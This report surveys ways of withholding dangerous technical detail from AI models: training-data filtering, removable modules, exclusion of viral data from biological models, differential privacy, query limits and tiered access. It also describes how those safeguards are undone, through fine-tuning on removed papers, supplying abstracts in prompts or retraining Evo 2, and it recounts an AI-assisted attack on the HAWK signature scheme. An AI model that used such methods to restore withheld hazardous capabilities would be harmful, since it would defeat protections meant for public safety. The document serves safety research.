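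In Decay World, 37 of 60 numerical predictions were right, and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. The usual mistake was to fall back on familiar physics and assume that energy decayed. A swing of 10 centimetres should shrink to about 3.7 centimetres in 100 seconds. If energy shrank by 1% a second instead, the swing would still be about 6.1 centimetres, because energy depends on the square of the swing.

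This is mildly encouraging for someone trying to withhold technical details. The models recovered the broad pattern easily but the exact quantities much less reliably, and one wrong quantity may make a procedure fail. They were also poor at noticing their errors. In each world, when the models reviewed their own attempts, they reported no mistakes in at least two-thirds of those that contained one.

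But the test probably understates what models can do with real gaps in their knowledge. In the invented worlds, a model's knowledge of physics led it towards wrong answers. Gemini, for example, kept reverting to Newton's law in the first world. If a developer withholds a real measurement, the missing value obeys the same laws as the values the model has seen, so the model's background knowledge helps. The models are also several releases old, and 15 attempts per world is a small sample.

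### The attack on HAWK

In mathematics, a model may need no observations. The clearest case with security consequences is the weakness that AI helped find in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that its designers had entered in a competition for US standards that resist quantum computers. The designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research centre CWI, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

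Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain type of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but they hadn't settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. Several copies of the model worked on the problem. One dismissed the crucial idea too early, another pursued it, and they exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack worked.

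The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. A computer performing a billion steps a second would need less than five minutes instead of 585 years. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but restoring HAWK's original security would require keys twice the size, which removes much of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from the competition on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published it.

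Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this weakness. No document stated it, so no filter could have removed it from the training data. The weakness followed from the published specification, which the designers had to release so that others could check it. A public key likewise determines a working secret key, just as a large number determines its prime factors, so only the difficulty of the computation protected the secret keys.

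Claude read widely in the literature, including the earlier work on symmetries, and used mathematical software. The human researcher, who wasn't an expert on lattices, gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. Nobody has tested whether Claude would have found the attack from the specification alone. Withholding the literature might have delayed the discovery, perhaps by a lot, but the attack could still in principle have been worked out from the specification.

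The same project also shows that much can remain out of a model's reach. The model sped up the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, by 200 to 800 times. The weakened version uses seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack still requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which are impossible to obtain in practice, and the full cipher remains unbroken. This protection isn't guaranteed to last, though. Anthropic notes that a year earlier, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers.

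A model can also check its own work in mathematics. Claude could run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovered the key, so the test worked like a login screen that accepts or rejects each guess. To prevent this, a developer would have to take away the model's ability to compute. Some results are harder to check. Two Anthropic researchers needed almost a month to become confident in the AES attack, which nobody can run from start to finish. But a model with a sandbox and enough computing power can test many mathematical ideas without contacting the outside world.

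### Facts that need measurement

A contingent fact is one that the reasoner's other knowledge does not determine. Examples are the strength of gravity on a newly discovered planet and the temperature at which a particular factory's glue sets best, unless somebody can calculate it.

Practical skills often depend on many such facts. A manufacturing process might have ten steps, each with four plausible settings, only one of which works. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, as many as for the 20-bit secret discussed earlier. Someone who can test only the finished product will need about 524,000 attempts on average. Testing each step separately takes at most three tests per step, or 30 in total.

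General knowledge reduces the number of combinations left to test. If a procedure has ten steps with four possible settings each, and the laws of chemistry rule out two settings at each step, the number of combinations falls from about a million (4¹⁰) to 1,024 (2¹⁰). Withholding particular facts therefore protects less when a model understands the general rules. The model doesn't need to deduce the exact temperature, because a short list of candidates may be enough.

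*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, 2026) tests how well models learn contingent facts when they can experiment. The benchmark contains 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of motion, such as gravity that weakens with distance at an unfamiliar rate, or invisible particles that pull on the visible ones. A model cannot work out which law applies by reasoning alone, so it has to choose experiments, study the resulting trajectories, and submit an explanation and a working program. Of eleven leading models, the strongest passed only half the worlds, and the models consistently failed where the law involved something hidden.

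Withheld measurements are harder for an AI to replace than withheld mathematics, because a laboratory can take weeks to produce a single result and needs equipment, materials and somebody to do the work, while a simulator returns results immediately and is very cheap to run. But the protection depends on the AI's access to experiments as well as its data. If a developer removes a set of measurements from training and then connects the model to an automated laboratory, or to a simulator accurate enough to replace one, the model has a way to obtain them again.

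## Withholding detail from training data

A developer can directly test the effect of withholding information by training two models in the same way, except with some material removed from one model's training data, and comparing what they can do. Most of these experiments remove a whole subject and not just its detail, so they test coarsening only indirectly, but they are still the best evidence on whether withholding information keeps a capability out of a model.

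Companies rarely publish such comparisons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filtering sexually explicit content and personal information out of the training data for the language model Beam, but leaves filters for individual harms to future training. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from research models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### A language model without the papers

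In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models trained on filtered data to know little about weapons-relevant biology without losing general knowledge. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related biology, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

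The filter has two steps. A program searches each document for 6,178 terms that are common in the relevant scientific papers and rare elsewhere. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stay in the training data. A small language model then classifies each remaining document as one to keep or remove. Together, the two steps added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skips the second step and deletes everything the keyword search flags.

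In one test, the keyword search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of what it flagged was irrelevant. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* says the training data contained over 400 million documents. If one document in a thousand was relevant, the search would have missed several thousand relevant documents.

Measuring what the models knew was also difficult. Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on both tests and on a broad test of general knowledge.

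| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Keywords, plus the second step late in training | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Keywords only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering removed nearly all of their advantage over guessing. On the multiple-choice test, it cut the advantage only by about half, from 18 percentage points to 9 or 10. Part of the remaining advantage may come from skill at taking multiple-choice tests, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect explains a similar gap in another of their experiments.

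Even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, so the experiment shows only that filtering can keep a modest amount of factual knowledge out of a small model. It doesn't test whether filtering would stop a much stronger model from planning or troubleshooting a project. The researchers also accept that their questions don't measure the ability to do harm.

### Putting the knowledge back

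When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further. To test how well filtering resists this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of the papers behind the test questions. The filtered models improved, but after 10,000 training steps they still scored below the unfiltered one. Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the suppression method the team used for comparison but didn't raise the filtered models' scores. Suppression probably leaves much of the knowledge in the model, where a little training can restore it, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject.

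The protection is still limited. The attack used about one 1,800th as much text as the original training and took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a longer attack would cost little. EleutherAI therefore describes the models as resistant to tampering rather than robust against it, and doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited amounts of good data. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main difficulty would be collecting that data, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. If so, the protection depends on how well other people guard the removed documents.

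An attacker may be able to get around filtering without retraining the model, by putting the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of relevant papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. Adding a suppression method made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no defence worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

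Filtering therefore offers little protection when a user or search tool supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the documents directly, so the model may add little. This argument is good when one abstract contains the answer, as in their test, but weaker when the answer requires combining hundreds of papers, which an agent can read much faster than a person. However, the test doesn't show that a filtered model could combine findings from that many papers, because picking an answer out of a paragraph is much easier.

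The results also depend on what developers remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities more effectively when it targets broad knowledge domains than narrower behaviours. Removing toxic text, for instance, has sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude without precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents. If they are right, technical detail is among the easier things to withhold.

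### Filtering words instead of documents

GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French although its developers had trained it on English documents. Some of those documents contained a few words of French, such as a quotation in the middle of an English paragraph. A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep such a quotation or delete it along with the English text around it.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that works on single tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, using medicine as a stand-in because models small enough for their budget have no dangerous capabilities to measure. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of a token to decide whether it is medical, since the word "virus" may belong to an article about computers. In one version, the model could read the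 medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. The other version, which worked better, replaced them with a placeholder.

The researchers measured the damage by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered model. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about one 7,000th of the computing power used to train the filtered model. Filtering whole documents did less damage, since an unfiltered model would need about one 30th. On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered models scored near chance. One filtered model wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The token-filtered models did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology but no worse in other subjects.

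These results depend on accurate labels. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and deliberately adding a small number of errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by deleting everything that looks remotely medical, but this makes the model worse at other subjects too, at least until it is large enough to learn them from the remaining text.

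The classifier also flags words about medicine, but a model can learn medicine from other words too. Rathi and Radford accept that it could miss some influential tokens. The grammar experiments described earlier also found that models can learn a rule indirectly, from sentences that don't illustrate it.

This filter removes a topic more precisely than a document filter does, but it doesn't make the information coarser, because it deletes general statements about medicine along with the exact doses. The same technique could coarsen a text if the classifier marked only the quantities, or only the steps of a procedure.

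### One model with removable parts

A hospital may need medical knowledge that a developer wants to withhold from everyone else, but training a separate model for each kind of user would be very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which stores knowledge of each restricted subject in a part of the model that the developer can delete.

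For each restricted subject, GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the network. On virology texts, the general part of the network and the virology module both help predict the next token, but training updates mainly the module and sometimes freezes the general part entirely. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model learns to work well with or without it. Deleting the virology module afterwards removes most of what the model learned from the virology texts.

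The researchers tested this on models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. Deletion also withstood retraining about as well as filtering did, while a method that suppressed knowledge in a finished model did not. With four modules, one training run can produce models with 16 different combinations of subjects, which would take 16 runs with filtering.

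GRAM worked better than filtering when some labels were missing. The researchers removed the labels from half the data, as might happen in a large collection that hasn't been fully checked. The filter treated the unlabelled texts as harmless, so the model learned from all of them. With GRAM, every module was active while the model read an unlabelled text, but the relevant module learned much more from it than the others did. Deleting that module therefore removed much of what a filter would have missed. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, had found a similar advantage with an earlier method of this kind.

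A complete GRAM model still contains everything it learned, so its developer has to keep the modules secure or delete them before publishing the weights. The tests measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out a task. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

### Does filtering keep up with larger models?

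Rathi and Radford's token filter became more effective with scale, and so did GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. On the removed subject, the larger models fell further behind an unfiltered model of the same size, and they recovered less of that gap when retrained on the subject.

This is encouraging, but it is a relative measure. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms. For example, if a developer increases computing power tenfold from an original budget C, the slowdown from filtering might grow from a factor of 100 to a factor of 500. The old model was as good at the removed subject as an unfiltered model trained with C/100 of computing power, and the new one is as good as an unfiltered model trained with C/50. Its effective training in that subject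 has doubled, even though its relative disadvantage has grown fivefold. To stop models from improving at the removed subject, the slowdown has to grow at least as fast as the computing power.

Rathi and Radford add that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses or a search tool finds. The language models in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether this happens in the largest models.

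### Biological models without viruses

Developers of biological models have already excluded data for safety reasons, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite two examples. Excluding viral proteins from the training data of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, noticeably reduced its performance on tests about viruses. The genomic model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. It did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people.

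Evo 2's weights are public, so other researchers could test how well the exclusion holds. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that further training could partly undo it. They measured how well the model predicted which mutations help a virus evade the immune system, for a virus it had not been trained on. The original model scored no better than chance (0.5), the retrained model scored 0.59, and a specialised tool scored 0.8.

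The score is the probability that the model ranks a random mutation with the property above a random one without it. A score of 0.6 is weak. Suppose 50 of a factory's 1,000 parts are faulty and an inspector has time to check 100. Picking parts at random would find about 5 faulty ones. If the test results for good and faulty parts follow bell curves of equal width, a test with a score of 0.6 would find about 9, and a test with a score of 0.8 about 21. So the retrained model learned something, but it would still miss most of the mutations a user was looking for.

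The evidence for a broader recovery is weaker still. The retrained model also got better at predicting the genomes of viruses it hadn't seen, but its advantage over a control model, retrained on viruses that infect only bacteria, wasn't statistically significant. Black and colleagues note that computing limits forced them to use a restricted version of Evo 2, so the full model might recover more. They also want tests that could rule out harm, because a poor average score doesn't show that a model never produces anything dangerous.

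*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Retraining raised the correlation between Evo 2's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory measurements from 0.03 to 0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This was close to the result for a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses. Predictions drawn from Evo 2's internal representations reached the same correlation without any retraining, and the researchers concluded that the exclusion had not kept all the relevant knowledge out of the model.

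Both results are easy to overstate. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings, so the retrained model had caught up with a model that was poor at the task. As a control for the second result, the researchers ran the same test on a language model that hadn't been trained on genomes and got a correlation of about 0.10. Much of the signal in Evo 2's representations may therefore have little to do with what Evo 2 learned about biology. In their summary for general readers, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call the recovered abilities too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponised today.

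Still, excluding data is a weak safeguard for a more capable model if other people can retrain the model on public data to reverse the exclusion. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, reports that coding agents have made this kind of retraining easier for people without a background in biology. Developers of future models can't rely on retraining being too difficult.

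### A ladder of pathogen data

One response is to control the data itself. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which rank data by what a model could learn from it. In general terms, the levels are as follows.

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
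| 2 | How certain animal viruses behave, such as which species they can infect |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people behave, such as how easily they spread |
| 4 | What makes altered forms of potentially pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones |

Level 0 data would stay open to everyone. Restrictions would increase with each level from level 1, and would include secure research environments for sensitive data. The controls would apply only to newly created data. Governments would lift them for a virus that was causing a major outbreak, because scientists would need to share results quickly.

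Limiting training data to level 1 would be a clear case of coarse-graining, because a model would get the genomes without the functional measurements. Levels 2 and 3 both contain functional measurements, but level 2 covers animal viruses and level 3 covers human viruses. If a model trained up to level 2 were much less dangerous than one trained up to level 3, the reason might be the missing data on human viruses rather than coarser information. Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels preliminary and want researchers to test them.

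### Must the data be close to the capability?

The ladder is based on the assumption that a model needs closely related data to acquire a capability. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that cells and organisms are so complex and noisy that a virus's behavior is hard to predict from its genome alone. If so, withholding functional measurements should keep a model from learning to predict function, even if it was trained on many genomes.

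But genomes do contain information about function, because natural selection removes many harmful mutations and the variants that survive are evidence of what works. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026), Evo 2 learned patterns shaped by natural selection just by predicting the next letter of DNA, and can use them to predict the effects of genetic changes. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone.

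Protein folding provides some of the best evidence that a model can generalise beyond its training data. OpenFold is an open reproduction of AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. *OpenProteinSet*, a paper by OpenFold's developers, reports average accuracy scores of 73.8 for OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold2 on 90 test cases, so OpenFold is a fair substitute for AlphaFold2. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues trained OpenFold on deliberately reduced data and found that it generalised well even when they removed nearly all examples of some classes of local structure, such as helices. Black and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think that a genomic model might also fill in what its developers had excluded.

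Other experiments with the same kind of network show the limits of generalisation. Some proteins can take more than one shape. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes CFold, a version of AlphaFold2 trained without their alternative shapes. CFold predicted 57% of these shapes correctly, mostly ones that differed slightly or moderately from a shape it had seen. It systematically failed on fold-switching proteins, which rearrange much more of their structure. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, used CFold to test whether AlphaFold2 had learned general principles of folding or had memorised such shapes. As their title suggests, some of AlphaFold2's correct predictions depended on having those shapes in its training data.

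Wei and colleagues found that retraining Evo 2 on close relatives of an excluded virus quickly restored the model's ability to predict that virus's genome. More distant relatives helped much less, and in one case they made no significant difference. A filter that removes one virus but keeps its close relatives is therefore unlikely to achieve much.

These findings support a weaker form of Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption, in which the data needn't contain the capability but must contain enough for a model to develop it. This is difficult for developers to apply because nobody knows what a model can develop from its data until someone has trained it. Improved models could also develop more from the same data, so an exclusion that works today may be too narrow for the next model.

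The cost of measurements also suggests that close data matter. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold2 cost about $1 million, while the experiments that produced the protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion. More computing power could hardly have made up for a lack of those structures at the time. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck for harmful biological capabilities too, but they consider the question open and expect the answer to vary by problem.

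### Varying the detail and not the topic

No published experiment appears to have trained otherwise identical models on the same dangerous or nearly dangerous topic at several levels of detail. The image classifiers that learned from group proportions come closest in method. They trained on the same pictures with coarser labels, and with ten classes this barely reduced their accuracy. But each picture of a cat or house number has a simple right answer, so the result is weak evidence about procedures with many exact steps.

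CFold's training data covered protein structure but left out particular shapes. This is closer to withholding detail, and it protected the shapes that differed most from the rest. However, the data left out whole examples instead of blurring them. A coarse version would have included the approximate outline of each alternative shape, which might have been enough for the model to work out the details.

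O'Brien and colleagues also tried keeping the topic but replacing the true details with false ones. They had another model rewrite the biology papers in two ways. One set contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other replaced much of the content with school-level cell biology. They added these documents to the training data of filtered models. The models learned the real facts slightly more slowly during retraining, but the researchers found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Training on the false papers often raised the models' scores on the biology questions.

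The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on the tests. This suggests a problem for coarse-graining, because a text without any correct details may still teach the vocabulary and general outline of a subject. But the evidence is weak, since the gain may reflect only test-taking skill. Coarse statements could also help a model more than false ones, because they are true.

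A direct experiment could use medicine, as Rathi and Radford did. Researchers would prepare four versions of the same training data and train a model on each. The first version would keep every detail. The second would replace exact figures with ranges, such as "a low dose" for "5 milligrams". The third would keep only general findings, such as which type of drug treats which disease, and the fourth would contain nothing about medicine. Neutral text would fill the gaps, so every model would train on the same amount of text.

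The researchers would then test each model on both general and exact questions, first without any documents and then with a few detailed ones in the prompt. They would also retrain each model on the full text and count how many tokens it needed to catch up. If the models trained only on general findings caught up much faster than those trained on no medicine, coarsening would protect less than removing the subject, even if both kinds of model had failed the same exam before retraining.

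## Noise, query budgets and controlled access

Coarsening often fails because the recipient knows something that the publisher didn't allow for. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting how much any single record can affect a published result, a limit that holds whatever else the recipient knows. Other safeguards leave the data exact and restrict access to it.

### Adding noise to a count

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the standard definition of differential privacy. Let M be the program that publishes results, D and D′ any two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible results. Then

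Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, and in the simplest methods it is zero.

Suppose a hospital has 412 patients with diabetes, including Ben. Without him, the count would be 411. Before publishing the count, the hospital adds a random error x from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

e^(−|x|/b) / 2b, where b = 1/ε

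If ε is 0.5, then b is 2. The published count is off by 2 on average, and by no more than 6 in 95% of cases.

Suppose the hospital publishes 415. The error is 3 if Ben is in the count (a true count of 412) and 4 if he isn't (411), so this result is e^(−3/2) / e^(−4/2) = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely if he is in the count. No published figure can be more than e^0.5 times as likely under one count as under the other, because the two counts differ by only 1.

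An attacker who knows every other patient's diagnosis could work out Ben's from the exact count. With the noisy count, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that Ben has diabetes can end up at most 62% sure. Outside information can make the attacker more confident to begin with, but it can't make the noisy count reveal more about Ben's record.

### How questions use up the budget

If the hospital answers the same question 100 times with fresh noise, an attacker can average the answers. The standard deviation of the error falls from 2.8 to 0.28, which is enough to tell 411 from 412 about 96% of the time.

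Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the values of ε. A hundred answers at 0.5 each total 50, and e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, so the guarantee is meaningless. A publisher therefore sets a total budget in advance and stops answering when that budget runs out.

To answer 100 questions with a total budget of 0.5, the hospital can use only 0.005 for each, which raises the average error to 200. That would ruin a count of 412 but hardly matter for a count of 100,000. The hospital can save some of the budget by storing each answer and repeating it when someone asks the same question, but a new question about an overlapping group still uses up some of it.

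Allowing a small δ makes the budget last longer. 10,000 questions at 0.01 each add up to 100, but with a δ of one in a million, a more careful calculation gives a total of about 6.3. But no method of accounting can make the budget unlimited, because Dinur and Nissim's theorem shows that accurate enough answers to enough questions reveal almost the whole database.

### Population facts and skills

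The standard example of a fact that differential privacy doesn't hide is that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who learns this from a large study can raise a smoker's premium even if the smoker never took part in the study.

Under the definition, this isn't a breach, since the study's conclusion doesn't depend on Ben's record.

If developers want to keep an AI from learning a skill, this exemption covers most of what they want to hide, because a skill consists mostly of patterns that appear in many records.

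The protection weakens with each additional record that contains the same fact. If ε is 0.5 for one document, it is 5 for a group of ten documents that state the same fact, so the limit on the ratio rises from e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 to e^5 ≈ 148.

If a developer treated all the texts on virology as a single record to keep a model from learning the subject, the trained model would have to be almost the same as one that had never seen those texts. Deleting them would be simpler. If the developer protected every other subject in the same way, the model could learn hardly anything.

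Differential privacy can help withhold a detail that appears in only one document and doesn't follow from anything else, such as a temperature that one laboratory measured and reported once. But the guarantee provides little protection once enough other documents repeat the detail.

### A language model trained with noise

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, in September 2025. Sinha and McKenna (*VaultGemma*, 2025) describe it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy.

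Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, calculates how each would change the model's parameters, and applies the average change. Private training also shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the total. The size limit keeps any single example from affecting the model much, and the noise hides most of the effect it does have.

The guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ignoring the tiny δ, an attacker who is initially 50% sure that a particular text was in the training data could become at most about 88% sure. This is a worst-case limit. In practice, the developers gave the model 50-token extracts from about a million training samples and found no case in which it reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. They found some memorisation in every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy.

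The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. A long document fills several sequences. According to the technical report (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the developers also included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy of a sequence separately. For a passage that appears seven times, ε can therefore be as high as 14, which allows a ratio of about 1.2 million.

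The noise made the model much less capable. The table compares its scores with those of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and a similar-sized Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

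Sinha and McKenna put the loss at roughly five years of progress. VaultGemma lost the most on trivia, which depends on particular facts, so the noise removed detail more than general ability. But its scores on the other two tests were also 27% and 36% lower than Gemma 3's. The comparison isn't exact, because Gemma 3 is a newer design than Gemma 2, which VaultGemma is based on.

### How often must a fact appear?

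Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that occurred in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that occurred in many. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models learn facts.

In the first test, several models wrote encyclopedia articles and a program checked their claims. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model twice its size trained on the same mixture of data. The figure for GPT-2 was 39.1%, although Wikipedia's articles on these topics appeared only after it was trained. Its training data may have covered some of them through other sources.

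They then trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, a model that had already had ordinary pretraining could learn a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even when they appeared 60 times per pass.

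VaultGemma has an ε of only 2 and still answers some trivia questions, so differential privacy may not hide widely repeated facts as well as these results suggest. The difference probably comes from the size of the training runs. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences each, so a common fact could outweigh the noise, whereas the invented facts came from a very small dataset. A developer therefore can't tell from ε alone how often a dangerous detail must appear before a model learns it.

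Ramesh and colleagues also found that noise made models state more falsehoods, rather than just omit what they hadn't learned. This is a drawback for honest users, who can't easily tell where the model's knowledge stops.

No larger language model appears to have been pretrained in this way since VaultGemma. Google has continued to work on private fine-tuning. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presents it as a way for companies to protect their own data, but it protects only the data used for fine-tuning. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that a model may already have memorised sensitive details in pretraining, and Ramesh and colleagues found no significant loss of earlier knowledge after private fine-tuning.

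### Limiting the number and overlap of questions

A database can also give exact answers but restrict which questions people can ask. Suppose a payroll database requires each total to cover at least 20 people, and any two totals to have at most two people in common. This stops someone from subtracting the total for 47 engineers from the total for 48, because the two groups share 47 people. It also blocks the tracker attack that revealed Grace's salary.

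An attacker can still combine more totals. Take a total that includes Grace and 19 other people. To isolate her salary, the attacker has to cancel out the other 19, and each further total can cancel at most two of them. The attack therefore needs at least ten more totals, or 11 altogether. In general, with a minimum group size of k and a maximum overlap of r, it takes at least

1 + (k − 1) / r

totals. But an attacker who already knows 15 of the 19 other salaries has only four left to cancel, and might need just three totals. Unlike differential privacy, overlap limits get weaker as the attacker's auxiliary information grows.

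They also block a lot of ordinary work. A manager who has asked for the total pay of all engineers couldn't then ask for the total pay of the Lyon office if more than two engineers worked there.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limiting how much data each user can retrieve in a given period, which makes it harder to copy a whole database. But a limit on speed doesn't stop a patient user. In the example of a hospital that rounds its counts, 20,000 random questions were enough to rule out every seriously wrong reconstruction. At 100 questions a day, an agent would need 200 days to ask them, but 200 accounts could do it in one day. The limit therefore has to cover all users' questions combined, and one user could then use up the allowance for everyone else.

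Neither kind of limit hides general patterns, because a single large total can be enough to reveal one.

### Sending the code to the data

In a secure research environment, researchers send their code to the data and receive only results that someone has checked. Bloomfield and colleagues point to health-data services that already work this way, including OpenSAFELY in England. For pathogen data, they propose isolated computers with no inbound internet connection, controls on what software researchers can install, and in some cases a public log of every analysis.

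These rules make linkage much harder, because a researcher can't freely bring in a second dataset to match against the first. They also prevent bulk copying. But they don't remove what the researcher already knows, and an AI agent working inside the environment would still have everything it learned in training.

The results can also reveal hidden values, as the five totals in Dwork's brewery example did. Checkers therefore need a record of earlier releases and a way to test them together.

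Checking is much harder when the result is a trained model. A table of 100 three-digit figures contains at most about 1,000 bits, and a person can read all of it. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each contains 112 billion bits, and nobody can tell what it has learned by reading them. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose barring researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. A model could still develop a capability inside the environment, and its answers would still need checking.

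This approach works for many health studies in existing environments, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that those studies don't include large-scale AI training. Such training might require special computing clusters or partnerships with large cloud companies, which small laboratories would probably find hardest to afford.

### Tiered access to biological tools

Controls on data don't cover tools already trained on it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes sorting biological tools into four risk levels and checking users more strictly at the higher levels. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, gives examples of tools at the lowest and highest levels. A program that predicts protein interactions might be at the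 lowest level, with no checks. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with functional data might be at the highest, where users would have to document their project and have institutional oversight.

The checks also depend on how much of the tool a user receives. Someone with the weights can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and pass on copies, and the developer can't take the weights back. Carter and Butchello would therefore release only the lowest-risk tools in full to everyone. For other tools, a developer can offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer can then monitor requests and keep the safeguards in place, so it can safely give more people access than if it released the weights.

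Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold3, the successor to AlphaFold2. Anyone can use a version of it online, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

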